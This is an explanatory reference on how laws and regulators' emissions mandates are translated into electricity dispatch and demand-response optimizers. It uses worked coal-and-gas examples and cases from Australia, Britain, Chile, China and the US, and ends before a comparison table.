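# Legally Mandated Objectives in Grid and Demand-Response Optimizers, and How to Audit Their Trade-offs

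## What a grid optimizer decides and what a legal mandate adds

Electric grids store little of the energy they carry, so power plants have to match what customers use from moment to moment. In any hour, many combinations of plants, batteries and postponed consumption would balance supply and demand, and software now chooses among most of them. Such a program, called an optimizer, picks the allowed action that scores best on a stated objective. The score is nearly always an amount of money.

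Some laws now add a public aim to a grid optimizer's decisions, most often lower carbon dioxide emissions, and also call for cheap and reliable supply. A mandated objective is an aim that a law or regulator requires an optimizer, or its operator, to serve. The mandate is written in legal language, but the software needs a formula, and engineers wrote its existing one for a different purpose.

### Who runs the optimizers, and what they minimize

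The largest optimizers belong to market operators, the organizations that run a region's wholesale electricity market and high-voltage network. Generating companies offer amounts of power at stated prices, and the operator's software sets each plant's output to meet demand at the lowest cost within physical limits. This process is called economic dispatch, and US operators repeat it every five minutes, according to Van Hentenryck's *Optimization Learning* (2025). The default objective is to minimize the cost of the whole system, and in the United States it has a basis in statute. The Energy Policy Act of 2005, as quoted in a Department of Energy document, defines economic dispatch as running plants "to produce energy at the lowest cost to reliably serve consumers" within the operating limits of plants and lines. PJM, which operates the grid across much of the eastern United States, uses security-constrained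 economic dispatch (SCED). Its *SCED Overview* describes the objective as the lowest production cost for all generators together, subject to forecast demand, reserve requirements and network limits.

Demand response means changing when or how much electricity customers use, often by automatically controlling their devices. The federal energy regulator, FERC, defines it in its *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2025) to cover customers who change their normal consumption in response to prices that vary over time, and customers who are paid to cut back when wholesale prices are high or the grid is under strain. FERC's staff counted 33,272 MW of demand response in the seven US wholesale markets in 2024, enough to cover about 6.5% of their peak demand.

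A single household can rarely sell this flexibility itself. The New York utility Consolidated Edison, for example, pays $18 a month for each kilowatt of committed reduction but requires a pledge of 50 kW, according to Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Fair Aggregation in Virtual Power Plants*. Aggregators pool thermostats, car chargers and home batteries into what the industry calls a virtual power plant, and sell the combined response to a utility or a wholesale market. Tesla runs one from home batteries in California and Texas. It pays owners $2 to $5 for each kilowatt-hour discharged and stops discharging at the minimum charge the owner has set. The business is moving beyond single devices. In October, Martucci (2026) reported in *Smart thermostat aggregator rebrands, launches ‘whole-home’ virtual power plant* that the thermostat aggregator Renew Home had become Everyday Electric.

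By default, an aggregator maximizes its own profit, which is what the market pays for the pooled energy less what the aggregator pays its customers. In Chen and colleagues' model, each customer weighs the payment against the cost or discomfort of responding, so discomfort affects the aggregator's profit only through the payment needed to get a response. The model, which leaves out emissions, also shows that pricing for profit alone disadvantages customers with less flexibility to sell.

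At the small end sit controllers for one building. Hussain, Samar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch*, studied a commercial site in Portugal with rooftop solar panels and a 200 kWh battery. The objective is the site's electricity bill:

minimize the sum over all quarter-hours of (import price × energy bought − export price × energy sold)

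The import price was €0.09 per kWh at night, €0.20 at peak and €0.10 in between, and the export price was a flat €0.055. The modelled battery loses 5% when charging and 5% when discharging, so its round-trip efficiency (the share of the energy put in that comes back out) is about 90%. To deliver one kilowatt-hour at peak, the controller has to buy about 1.11 kWh at night, which costs 10 cents and replaces a purchase costing 20. The cycle lowers the bill even though it uses about a tenth more electricity. The best possible schedule, calculated with perfect knowledge of the year's demand and sunshine, cut the annual cost by 24.6%, or €7,734. The formula includes a price for every quarter-hour but no emissions figure, so the schedule would be the same whether the night-time power came from wind or coal.

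Home controllers follow the same pattern. The controller in *Should Belgians Install an Advanced Energy Management System in Their Electrified Dwelling?* (2026) minimizes electricity cost over a forecast horizon, using predictions of weather, prices and when the car will be plugged in.

Plenty of equipment runs on fixed rules and has no objective for a mandate to change, though a mandate can rewrite the rules. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) describes typical defaults: the battery charges when solar output exceeds the home's use, the car charger runs at full power until the car is full, and the heat pump follows the thermostat.

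### Economic dispatch as a small problem

An example with two power plants and one hour of 700 MW demand shows how a grid optimizer works. The coal plant is cheaper and dirtier than the gas plant. The last three columns show what the optimizer chooses.

| Plant | Capacity offered | Price | CO2 rate | Least-cost output | Cost | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 500 MW | $25/MWh | 1.0 t/MWh | 500 MW | $12,500 | 500 t |
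| Gas | 400 MW | $40/MWh | 0.4 t/MWh | 200 MW | $8,000 | 80 t |
| Total | 900 MW | | | 700 MW | $20,500 | 580 t |

Written out, the problem is:

minimize Σ cᵢ pᵢ

subject to Σ pᵢ = D

and 0 ≤ pᵢ ≤ Pᵢ for every plant i

Here i stands for a plant, coal or gas, and Σ means adding up over both. The software chooses only pᵢ, the output of plant i in megawatts. The plant's asking price is cᵢ, in dollars per megawatt-hour. D is demand, and Pᵢ is the most that plant i can produce. Because the period is one hour, each megawatt of output produces one megawatt-hour of energy, so the sum is in dollars.

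The two lines below the objective are constraints, conditions that the chosen action must meet. The optimizer fills demand from the cheapest offer upwards, using all 500 MW of coal and then 200 MW of gas. In real networks, a full power line can force an expensive plant to run while a cheap one elsewhere sits partly idle. *On Locational Marginal Emissions in Electricity Markets* (Sun and Cote, 2026) starts from the same simplified grid without line limits and then adds the lines. The formula doesn't use the CO2 column, so the optimizer would return the same answer if coal emitted ten times as much.

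A solver also computes a shadow price for each constraint, which is how much the total cost would fall if the constraint were one unit looser. One more megawatt of coal capacity would replace a megawatt-hour of gas at $40 with one of coal at $25, so the shadow price of the coal limit is $15. The shadow price of the gas limit is zero because 200 MW of gas capacity is already unused. The shadow price of the demand constraint is $40 because the gas plant adjusts when demand changes, so one megawatt-hour less demand means one megawatt-hour less gas generation.

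*Risk-Sensitive Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch* (2025) defines the locational marginal price, the price at each point of the grid, as the rate at which the lowest achievable cost changes with demand at that point. If the example's market pays both plants $40, customers pay $28,000 for the hour, while the offers add up to only $20,500. The $7,500 difference goes to the coal plant (500 MW at $15 each). "Least cost" in the optimizer therefore refers to the cost of production as offered, not what customers pay. A legal requirement for low cost could refer to either.

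Sun and Cote point out that these values can depend on the direction of the change. If demand had been 500 MW, with coal at full capacity and gas off, one more megawatt-hour would cost $40, but one fewer would save only $25.

### Reserve, and constraints that may bend

Power plants can fail without notice and forecasts can be wrong, so operators hold reserve capacity, which is spare output that plants can deliver at short notice. Van Hentenryck's version of the dispatch problem adds a reserve quantity rᵢ for each plant and requires the reserves to total at least R. It also requires pᵢ + rᵢ ≤ Pᵢ, so that the same megawatt cannot count as both energy and reserve.

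Suppose the operator needs 200 MW of reserve, and the gas plant has 200 MW free but can ramp up only 150 MW in the time allowed. Coal must then hold back the other 50 MW and gas makes up the lost energy, so the dispatch becomes 450 MW of coal and 250 MW of gas. The cost rises by $750 to $21,250, which is $15 for each megawatt of reserve moved onto coal. Emissions fall from 580 t to 550 t, although the reserve requirement doesn't target emissions. Reliability constraints often change emissions, in either direction, which complicates any claim that a mandate caused a change.

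If the requirement rises to 250 MW, no dispatch satisfies every condition, because the two plants together have 900 MW and demand takes 700, leaving at most 200 MW free. If every constraint were absolute, the software would return no answer, with five minutes to go before the next run. A soft constraint, which the optimizer may break at a set penalty, avoids this. At a penalty of $1,000 for each missing megawatt, for example, the optimizer accepts a shortfall of 50 MW and adds $50,000 to its score. Nobody necessarily pays that sum, but the penalty affects prices. If demand fell by one megawatt-hour, the coal plant could produce less, which would save $25 of coal and free a megawatt of reserve worth $1,000, so the shadow price of demand jumps from $40 to $1,025. Reducing gas output instead would save $40 but add no reserve, because the gas plant already provides the full 150 MW that it can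 ramp up in time. Market models routinely use soft constraints. The one in *PowerMarketJax* (2026) penalizes both unmet reserve and unserved demand, and takes the price of reserve from the shadow price of the reserve requirement.

Australia's market operator, AEMO, publishes its list of such penalties. Its *Schedule of Constraint Violation Penalty Factors* (2024) describes a dispatch engine that, when constraints conflict, breaks them in a pre-defined order of priority. The penalty for breaking a constraint is its factor times the market's price cap times the number of megawatts by which the solution misses the constraint. Every factor exceeds 1, because otherwise the engine would break a constraint rather than dispatch a plant with an expensive offer.

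In the June 2024 edition, cutting off customers carries a factor of 150, and the factors for the five services that support the grid's frequency after a loss of supply add up to 37. AEMO chose 150 because it is more than four times 37, which lets the engine give up all five services from four generating units before it disconnects anyone. (AEMO's *Policy and process documentation* lists a newer edition from December 2025, so individual factors may have changed.) The factors rank the constraints and don't estimate how much a blackout harms people. Likewise, if an emissions limit were added to the list, its factor would determine which constraints it yields to, but would be a poor measure of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide.

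### What a legal mandate adds

An engineer can write the US definition of economic dispatch as an optimization problem almost word for word, because it names one quantity to minimize and treats reliability and equipment limits as constraints. Newer duties are harder to write this way. Part 5 of Britain's Energy Act 2023, *Independent System Operator and Planner*, requires the national system operator to promote three objectives: net zero, security of supply, and efficiency and economy. The net zero objective refers to the country's 2050 target and its carbon budgets, which are national totals. The operator must act in the way that "it considers is best calculated" to promote all three, which leaves the balance between them largely to its own judgment.

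If the operator in the example has a legal duty to cut emissions, it has to choose a dispatch between the least-cost one and the lowest-emission one. The lowest-emission dispatch runs gas at its full 400 MW and coal at the remaining 300 MW, which costs $23,500 and emits 460 t. Each megawatt-hour moved from coal to gas adds $15 to the cost and removes 0.6 t of emissions. Engineers can implement the operator's choice with an emissions cap, a carbon price or a penalty, among other methods. These can all give the same dispatch for one hour, then give different ones when demand or fuel prices change. One of the two questions this reference follows is how a legal aim should enter the optimization problem and who should make that choice.

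The other question is what evidence would show that the system pursues the aim. Suppose the operator reports 460 t for the hour and credits its new duty. The duty may have worked, or a fault may have limited the coal plant to 300 MW. In that case, plain cost minimization, with no emissions term in the software, would have produced the same dispatch and the same 460 t. An auditor cannot tell from the reported tonnage which of these happened. The auditor needs access to the objective itself or a counterfactual, an estimate of what the same plants would have done in the same hour without the duty.

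## How a law becomes a number the software can use

Dispatch software needs a number, but energy laws rarely contain one. A legislature states a duty, governments choose targets, ministers or a regulator set a price or a limit on emissions, and an engineer enters that figure in a model. If the process stalls at any of these steps, a grid can run exactly as before despite having a climate duty in law. Australia has published most of its steps, so it is a good example.

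### Australia's value of emissions reduction

The stated objective of Australia's electricity law is to promote efficient investment in electricity services, and efficient operation and use of them, in the long-term interests of consumers. Until 2023 the law listed price, quality, safety, reliability and security as the measures of those interests. An Act of September 2023 added the achievement of government targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, or targets likely to help cut them. The Australian Energy Market Commission writes the market's detailed rules and may change them only where the change contributes to the objective. Its *How the national energy objectives shape our decisions* (2026) gives the objective's wording.

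The new clause refers to targets set by the federal, state and territory governments rather than containing its own. Those governments can revise their targets without amending the energy laws. The AEMC keeps the official list, which includes renewable energy and electric vehicle targets.

A national target does not settle how much a planner should pay to avoid one tonne. The country's energy ministers, who act jointly as the MCE, settled that in 2024 with a "value of emissions reduction" in dollars per tonne. The statement by the MCE (2024) averages two series. One starts from the 2022–23 market price of an Australian carbon credit, A$33 a tonne, and grows by 10% a year. The other is the median cost of cutting one more tonne in scenarios from the IPCC, the United Nations climate science panel. In symbols:

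value in year t = ½ × (33 × 1.1^(t − 2023) + IPCC cost in year t)

The Australian Energy Regulator (AER), which approves what network companies may spend, published the resulting yearly values in the March 2024 draft of its *Valuing emissions reduction*. The table compares some of them with the two series. The credit column applies the 10% growth, and the IPCC column is twice the published value minus the credit value.

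| Year | Carbon credit series (A$/t) | IPCC series (A$/t) | Published value (A$/t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 36 | 104 | 70 |
| 2030 | 64 | 146 | 105 |
| 2040 | 167 | 275 | 221 |
| 2050 | 433 | 407 | 420 |

The credit series reaches A$433 only because the formula assumes 27 years of 10% growth. At 5% growth, the 2050 value would be about A$265 instead of A$420. The ministers recommend testing results at 25% above and below the value, which in 2050 means A$315 to A$525. That range excludes A$265, so the test would not cover 5% growth.

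The final version of the AER's *Valuing emissions reduction* (2024) notes that the ministers' statement is not legally binding. However, a transitional clause in the electricity law requires the AER to follow any guidance it issues that contains the value and is consistent with the statement. The clause also requires network companies to follow that guidance when they test an investment.

The ministers meant to replace the interim value with a permanent one before their statement lapsed on 30 June 2026. The AEMC's guide, issued two days later, still has a table of interim values. The AER drafted its own guidance to apply until the regulator changes or withdraws it. An auditor who finds A$80 a tonne in a 2026 planning model therefore has to check which document supported the figure on the day of the decision.

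### Where the value applies, and where it stops

The AEMC uses the value to estimate the costs and benefits of a new market rule. AEMO, the market operator, uses it in the Integrated System Plan, its long-range plan for the grid. Network companies use it in the regulatory investment test, a cost-benefit test for transmission projects above A$7 million and local network projects above A$6 million. The ministers' statement also lists the AER's decisions on how much revenue network companies may collect as a use of the value.

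Suppose a new power line costs A$100 million and brings A$90 million of benefits in cheaper and more reliable supply. It fails the test by A$10 million. If it also avoids 150,000 tonnes of emissions, at the 2026 value of A$80 a tonne, the benefits rise by A$12 million and the line passes. If the value were 25% lower, the emissions benefit would be A$9 million and the line would fail.

The AEMC calls the value "a decision-making tool, not a new cost for consumers". The Centre for Independent Studies' *Impact of a Shadow Carbon Price on our Electricity Bills* treats it as a carbon price that households end up paying. In the example, nobody pays A$80 for each tonne, which supports the AEMC's view. But customers pay for an A$100 million line through their network charges, and the company would not have built it without the value.

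The AER can also choose when to apply the figure. In its guidance for seven network companies' 2024–29 budgets (AER, 2023), it expected to use the figure mainly where a company had used one in its own proposal. Few companies had done so, and only for a small part of their spending. Its later *An interim guidance note on emissions reduction* (2025) covers network spending more generally and is non-binding.

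According to guidance from AEMO (2023), which cites the minister's speech introducing the bill, the emissions component "is not intended to affect" how AEMO operates the wholesale market, including real-time dispatch and scheduling. So Australia's mandated emissions objective applies to the people who plan the grid and write its rules, but not to the dispatch engine, the software that runs the grid every five minutes.

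The gap is large in money terms. If the prices in the earlier two-plant example are in Australian dollars, switching from coal to gas costs A$15 for each 0.6 t of emissions avoided, so it pays for itself once avoiding a tonne is worth more than A$25. At A$80 a tonne, coal would cost the optimizer A$105 per megawatt-hour and gas A$72, so it would run gas first and emissions would fall from 580 t to 460 t. Real dispatch leaves out the A$80, so coal runs first.

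This also matters for the investment test, because the AER expects the market modelling behind AEMO's plan to reflect the value. If a planner's model dispatches plants as though emitting a tonne costs A$80, it will predict emission cuts from a new line that may not happen, because the actual dispatch engine has no such term. Whether this happens depends on how the planner set up the model, which can't be determined from the value alone.

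### Britain, Chile and China

Britain's Energy Act 2023 puts the duty on the system operator, whereas Australia put it on rule-makers and planners. The Act doesn't convert the duty into a number; Parliament did not rank the operator's three objectives (net zero, security of supply, and efficiency and economy) or say how much of one to give up for another. Carbon emissions still affect British dispatch through other laws. Fossil-fuel plants have to buy allowances under the UK emissions trading scheme and pay a top-up tax on their fuel, and their owners add both to the prices they offer. The operator's software can therefore favour cleaner plants by minimizing cost, without an emissions term. If an auditor found that Britain's dispatch had become cleaner after 2023, either the new duty or the carbon price could be the reason.

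Article 8 of Chile's 2014 tax reform, Law 20.780, set a tax of US$5 per tonne of CO2 on large combustion plants. The article excludes the tax from the system's marginal cost, which sets the wholesale price, when the marginal plant owes it. It also defines a plant's full cost as the variable cost used in dispatch plus the tax, so the cost used in dispatch does not include the tax. If a plant's full cost exceeds the market price, the companies that buy power from the system share the difference.

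Under this rule, the two-plant example keeps the same dispatch, price and emissions, with coal at 500 MW, gas at 200 MW and the price at $40. The government collects $2,900 on 580 t. The coal plant pays $2,500 of that out of its margin. The gas plant's full cost is $42, which is $2 above the price, so electricity buyers refund its $400. Including the tax in the dispatch cost would not have changed the dispatch, because the order of the two plants reverses at $25 a tonne and the tax is only $5. Two separate decisions weakened the Chilean mandate, the low rate and the exclusion of the tax from the dispatch cost, and raising the rate alone would not change the dispatch.

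China tried the reverse and took price out of the ranking. Provincial planners had traditionally given coal plants similar running hours, whatever their efficiency. In 2007 the central government issued trial rules for "energy-saving dispatch", which Guangdong, Guizhou, Henan, Jiangsu and Sichuan piloted. The rules put wind, solar and run-of-river hydropower first, followed in order by adjustable hydropower, nuclear, combined heat and power, gas, coal and oil. Within each class of fossil plants, those that burn the least fuel per kilowatt-hour run first, and ties go to the plant that pollutes less. If one coal plant burns 330 g of coal per kilowatt-hour and another burns 380 g, each megawatt-hour moved to the more efficient plant saves 50 kg of coal.

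A ranking like this doesn't need a dollar value for a tonne of emissions, because the regulator has decided to ignore cost. But it caused a revenue problem in China, which paid plants a set price for each kilowatt-hour. A plant that moved down the list sold less electricity and lost income its owners had counted on to repay their loans.

The national average for coal use cannot show how much the new ranking saved. According to the State Council, thermal plants used 370 g of coal per kilowatt-hour supplied in 2005 and 333 g in 2010. But over the same five years the government closed about 77 GW of small, inefficient plants, which would have lowered the average under any dispatch rule. The new ranking also applied only in the pilot provinces.

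### When the law changes under the software

US federal law has recently become less favorable to emission limits, while the dispatch objective has stayed the same. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy order a plant to generate during a war or an emergency, such as a sudden jump in demand or a shortage of electricity. Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, planned to close its coal-fired J.H. Campbell plant on 31 May 2025. The state's regulator and MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, had approved the plan after finding that the replacements would be cheaper and less polluting, according to the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026).

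Eight days before the planned closure, the Department of Energy ordered the plant to stay open. The order, quoted in a request for rehearing from the environmental law group Earthjustice (2025), required MISO and the owner to keep the plant "available to operate" and required MISO to "employ economic dispatch" to minimize cost to ratepayers.

Such an order adds a plant to the optimizer's list but doesn't change the objective. Suppose that in the two-plant example, an old 300 MW coal plant that was due to close must stay available. It offers power at $35/MWh and emits 1.1 t/MWh. Because it is cheaper than gas, the optimizer runs it at 200 MW and turns the gas plant off. The minimized cost falls from $20,500 to $19,500, and emissions rise from 580 t to 720 t. A before-and-after comparison would show a 24% rise in emissions, even though the code hasn't changed and the software is working correctly.

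The optimizer's cost also leaves out the expense of keeping an old plant fit to run. Walton (2026), in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant online*, reports that the owner has spent more than $300 million keeping Campbell open. In May the owner's lawyer put the net cost at $43 million, according to Canary Media, while opponents estimated much more. The two company figures probably differ mainly because the net cost subtracts what the plant earned by selling power. The expense can also arise when a plant produces no power. Utility Dive's *FERC rejects 202(c) coal plant cost recovery* (2026) reports that utilities in the Northwest owe nearly $20 million for a 90-day order covering the Centralia coal unit, although the unit produced nothing.

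Section 202(c) also restricts orders that may conflict with an environmental law. Under such an order, the plant may generate only during the hours necessary to meet the emergency and serve the public interest, and the order must minimize environmental harm as far as practicable. Economic dispatch doesn't apply the limit on hours by itself, because it runs a plant whenever the offer is cheap enough, even on a mild afternoon with plenty of spare capacity. Somebody would have to decide which hours are necessary, and an engineer would then have to set the plant's maximum output to zero in all the others.

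In *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2025), the Department of Energy argued that the emergency was real and repeated its finding that "additional dispatch of the Campbell Plant is necessary". This goes further than requiring the plant to be available, because an available plant may never run under economic dispatch. *Niskanen Center files amicus brief in federal suit over DOE's intervention* (Olson, Sercy and Norris, 2026) describes an opposing court brief, joined by the economists Paul Joskow and Richard Schmalensee, that called the order unnecessary.

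On 11 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 3–0 against the department (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*). The judges read section 202(c) as covering a risk of substantial harm from an electricity shortage that requires immediate action by the department in particular. They wrote that the department's broader reading would let it "pick its preferred power sources" in any state. They were also concerned that frequent interventions would "threaten the stability of the energy market" (Howland 2026, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

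The plant is still open. In November the department issued a seventh order, which runs to 12 February 2027 and again calls for economic dispatch. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026), Secretary Chris Wright said that keeping plants like Campbell available has prevented blackouts and "likely saved lives". The announcement also cites a federal review of last winter's Arctic cold, which found a need for plants that operators can turn on when needed. By early 2026 Utility Dive had counted orders for six plants, totaling about 4,300 MW, and the department had let none lapse. On 30 November it added a coal plant in Florida, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida* (2026).

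The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has meanwhile withdrawn limits that would have applied directly to power plants. On 14 September 2026 it repealed most of the 2024 Carbon Pollution Standards. The repeal covers the guidelines for existing coal, oil and gas steam plants, and the carbon-capture-based standards for new baseload gas turbines and for coal plants undergoing large modifications. EPA (2026) estimates savings of up to $310 billion and proposes to repeal all remaining greenhouse gas standards for fossil-fuel plants. In February, EPA (2026) had also repealed the 2024 amendments to its limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from coal and oil plants.

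These rules would have changed the inputs to a dispatch optimizer without adding a term to its objective. A plant that had to capture its carbon would offer at a higher price, and one that closed would drop off the list of available plants. One provision would also have needed a constraint in the code. The 2024 rule counted a new gas turbine as base load once it sold more than 40% of its potential output over twelve months, so an owner who wanted to avoid carbon capture would have limited a 400 MW turbine to about 1.4 million MWh a year. The repeal removed the reason for that limit, but software that includes it will keep restricting the turbine until an engineer deletes it.

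The engineer may have to put it back if the court strikes down the repeal. Environmental and health groups sued within days, as Gopal (2026) reported in *Environmental and Public Health Groups Sue Over the Trump EPA's Latest Attempt*. On 1 October, 21 states and several cities asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the repeal. They argue that the EPA failed to weigh reasonable alternatives or the health and climate costs, according to the Associated Press' *States and cities sue over Trump's EPA eliminating rule that limits emissions* (2026). The EPA holds that Congress never authorized it to regulate power plants to protect the global climate, and that ending all US power-plant CO2 would have no meaningful effect on warming. An optimizer that followed this position would give a tonne of CO2 a value of zero.

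### Fixing the trade-off in advance, or leaving it open

Dispatch software runs every five minutes, so if emissions are to count, somebody has to decide beforehand how much, by setting a price, a cap or a ranking. Legislators tend to leave that decision for later. The AEMC says it has "the discretion to weight each of these components" as it considers appropriate in each case, and the British operator has similar discretion. Australian ministers set a price per tonne of emissions but did not fix how emissions should be weighed against the other components, adding that the emissions component "does not take priority" over them.

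When a weight is fixed in advance, a tonne counts the same in every project, companies can plan around the weight, and auditors have something to check. An official under pressure in a cold week can't quietly set it aside. In the Campbell case, a loosely bounded power allowed a succession of 90-day emergency orders to replace a closure plan that had taken years of review.

The first argument for discretion is that the fixed number may be poor. Half of Australia's 2050 value depends on one assumed growth rate. A weight chosen in a calm year may also be wrong in a drought, a war or a fuel shortage. China's ranking gave cost no weight, which shows how a fixed rule can leave out something important. The choice between lower bills and lower emissions is also political, so it is reasonable to argue that an accountable body should make it openly each time.

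Much of the public argument is about how large the weight should be. The Justice and Equity Centre's *Embedding emissions reduction in the National Energy Objectives* describes its work to make emissions a central consideration in every decision about Australia's energy system. A fixed value of A$20 would serve that goal less well than a sympathetic regulator with full discretion. Critics of the shadow carbon price would presumably welcome the A$20 value.

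How often a decision recurs is the stronger basis for choosing between a fixed weight and case-by-case discretion. Dispatch happens more than 100,000 times a year with broadly the same trade-off, so little judgment is lost by using a fixed weight that is reviewed on a published schedule. A major power line or a plant closure is closer to a one-off, and a regulator can study it for months, so discretion makes more sense there. The regulator could publish the value per tonne of emissions implied by each decision, which would leave the judgment with the regulator and let outsiders check it for consistency. For example, if it approves an option that costs A$30 million more and avoids 100,000 t, it has valued a tonne at A$300 or more, unless the option has other benefits. If it then rejects another option that would have avoided emissions at A$60 a tonne, it owes the public a reason.

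## Four ways to put the mandate into the optimizer

After someone decides how much a tonne of emissions should count in dispatch, an engineer has to decide where to put that figure in the optimization problem. It can be a price in the objective, a cap in the constraints, or a penalty for exceeding a cap. The engineer can also rank emissions strictly above or below cost, without using a figure. The choice matters because a price of $30 a tonne and a penalty of $30 a tonne can lead to different dispatches.

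The earlier coal and gas example shows how each method works. Coal costs $25/MWh and emits 1.0 t/MWh, while gas costs $40/MWh and emits 0.4 t/MWh. The possible dispatches range from the cheapest ($20,500 and 580 t) to the cleanest ($23,500 and 460 t), and each tonne avoided costs $25.

### A price in the objective

The engineer adds the cost of emissions to each plant's offer and leaves the constraints alone:

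minimize Σ (cᵢ + λeᵢ) pᵢ

Here eᵢ is the emissions rate of plant i in tonnes per megawatt-hour, and λ is the price in dollars per tonne. At $20 a tonne, coal counts as $45 and gas as $48, so coal still runs first and emissions stay at 580 t. At $30, coal counts as $55 and gas as $52, so gas runs first and the dispatch jumps to 300 MW of coal and 400 MW of gas. At exactly $25, both count as $50, every split between the two dispatches gets the same score, and the solver may return any of them.

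A real market has hundreds of offers with different break-even prices, so emissions fall in smaller steps as the price rises. The break-even price also depends on the emissions rates that the engineer enters. In *Reducing electric grid emissions using flexible data centers*, Chen, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) added a scaled CO2 term to the objective of a close replica of the Texas electricity market. They used it to find the largest emissions cut that a flexible data center could achieve, and no single signal that a data center might follow, such as the electricity price, matched that cut. Their emissions rates were 0.82 t/MWh for coal and 0.49 t/MWh for gas. Using those rates in the two-plant example shrinks the gap between the plants' rates from 0.6 to 0.33 t/MWh and raises the break-even price from $25 to about $45, so a price of $30 would have no effect.

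Controllers for single buildings can use the same method. *Carbon-aware Market Participation for Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) simulated one under a range of carbon taxes. With no tax, the controller reached its lowest energy cost, $653 a day, and its highest emissions, 20.4 t a day. The paper reports that carbon-aware control lowers both cost and emissions, but that can only be true against some other baseline, because a tax cannot reduce the energy cost below the minimum the untaxed controller already found.

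California's market operator, CAISO, already uses a carbon price in dispatch. CAISO's *Locational Marginal Price* (2026) defines the price at each point of the grid as the sum of four parts: energy, congestion, losses and greenhouse gas cost. In the two-plant example with a carbon price of $30 a tonne, one more megawatt-hour would come from coal, and carbon would make up $30 of the $55 price.

### A cap as a constraint

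A cap leaves the objective as it was and adds one line to the constraints:

Σ eᵢpᵢ ≤ E

Suppose the cap E is 500 t. Supplying all 700 MWh from gas would emit 280 t, and each megawatt-hour switched to coal adds 0.6 t. The remaining 220 t therefore allow 366.7 MWh of coal. Gas supplies the other 333.3 MWh, and the total cost is $22,500. Loosening the cap by one tonne would let 1.67 MWh move back to coal and save $25, so the shadow price of the cap is $25 a tonne.

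A cap of 600 t would have no effect and a shadow price of zero, because the cheapest dispatch already complies. Emissions trading systems have the same property. In the model in *Modelling and Calibration of Climate-Related Credit Risk Under the Emissions Trading System* (2026), the carbon price is zero whenever firms would emit less than the cap without a carbon price. No dispatch can meet a cap below 460 t.

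The period a cap covers also affects its cost. Suppose the gas plant's price rises to $52 in the next hour, so that avoiding a tonne costs $45 instead of $25. With a cap of 500 t in each hour, the optimizer avoids 80 t in the first hour for $2,000 and 80 t in the second for $3,600. With a single cap of 1,000 t for both hours, it avoids 120 t in the first hour, the maximum possible, and only 40 t in the second. Total emissions are the same, but the extra cost falls from $5,600 to $4,800.

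To make that saving, the software needs a forecast in the first hour of what gas will cost in the second, and an annual cap would need a forecast for the whole year. CAISO handles a related problem by adding to a plant's costs in the market. In a filing to the federal regulator, CAISO (2018) gave the example of a gas plant whose emissions limit translates into a fixed number of start-ups, running hours and megawatt-hours. The daily market looks only 24 hours ahead and would use up this allowance too early. Under CAISO's *Opportunity Cost Calculation for Use-Limited Resources*, the plant's costs can include an extra amount for the value of running later. If running now would use up an hour in which the plant could later earn $18/MWh above its costs, a plant with costs of $40/MWh would enter the market at $58/MWh.

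However, a limit on one plant does not limit the whole grid. In the two-plant example with a carbon price of $30, the gas plant at $58 would count as $70 and the coal plant as $55, so coal would run first again and emissions would rise from 460 t to 580 t.

### A strict priority order

With a strict priority order, the optimizer solves two problems in turn. Sun and Cote's proposed market design puts cost first:

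1. Find the lowest possible cost, C*.
2. Among the dispatches that cost exactly C*, choose the one with the lowest emissions.

In the example only one dispatch costs $20,500, so the second step cannot change it and emissions stay at 580 t. Emissions affect the result only when dispatches tie on cost. Suppose a second gas plant also offers 400 MW at $40 but emits 0.6 t/MWh. The two gas plants can split the 200 MW in any proportion at the same cost. The second step assigns all of it to the cleaner plant, so gas emissions are 80 t instead of up to 120 t.

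Sun and Cote point out that such ties are common in planning models, where modelers often assume the same cost for every plant of a type. Ties are presumably rarer among real offers. AEMO treats two offers as tied only if their prices, adjusted for network losses, are within a millionth of a dollar of each other, and it then splits the output in proportion to the size of the offers. In the example, each gas plant would supply 100 MW and together they would emit 100 t, so breaking the tie by emissions instead would save 20 t at no extra cost. But if the cleaner plant's offer were $40.01 instead of $40.00, the strict order would choose the dirtier plant, giving up 40 t of reductions to save $2, or five cents a tonne.

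Putting emissions first has the opposite flaw. The optimizer would choose the 460 t dispatch here even if gas cost $1,000/MWh. China came close to this in a trial that ranked plants without regard to cost.

A tolerance makes the order less rigid. If the regulator allows the optimizer to spend up to 5% more than the minimum, the budget is $21,525. The cleanest dispatch within that budget uses 431.7 MW of coal and 268.3 MW of gas and emits 539 t. This is again a cap, but on cost instead of emissions.

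### A soft cap with a penalty

A soft cap adds a new variable, s, for the number of tonnes above the cap, and a penalty π for each of them:

minimize Σ cᵢpᵢ + πs

subject to Σ eᵢpᵢ ≤ E + s, with s ≥ 0

With a 500 t cap and a penalty of $20 for each tonne over it, complying adds $2,000 to the cost. The cheapest dispatch exceeds the cap by 80 t and adds only $1,600 in penalties, so the optimizer breaks the cap. It will do so in every hour like this one unless the gas plant's price drops below $37. The operator could truthfully report that its software has an emissions cap, even though the dispatch would be the same without one.

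At $30 a tonne the optimizer complies, and a penalty of $3,000 would give the same dispatch. A soft cap therefore works like a hard cap as long as complying costs less per tonne than the penalty, and like a carbon price when it costs more.

ERCOT, which operates the grid for most of Texas, does the same calculation for overloaded power lines. Its *Methodology for Setting Maximum Shadow Prices for Network and Power Balance Constraints* (2025) sets a penalty of $4,500 for each megawatt over the limit on certain high-voltage lines. If moving one megawatt-hour between two plants relieves the line by 0.02 MW, the optimizer makes the move if the plants' prices differ by up to $90 (4,500 × 0.02). For the emissions cap, the equivalent figure is $20 × 0.6 = $12, which is less than the $15 difference between coal and gas.

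The table compares the methods at the original gas price and at $52. The costs exclude carbon charges and penalties.

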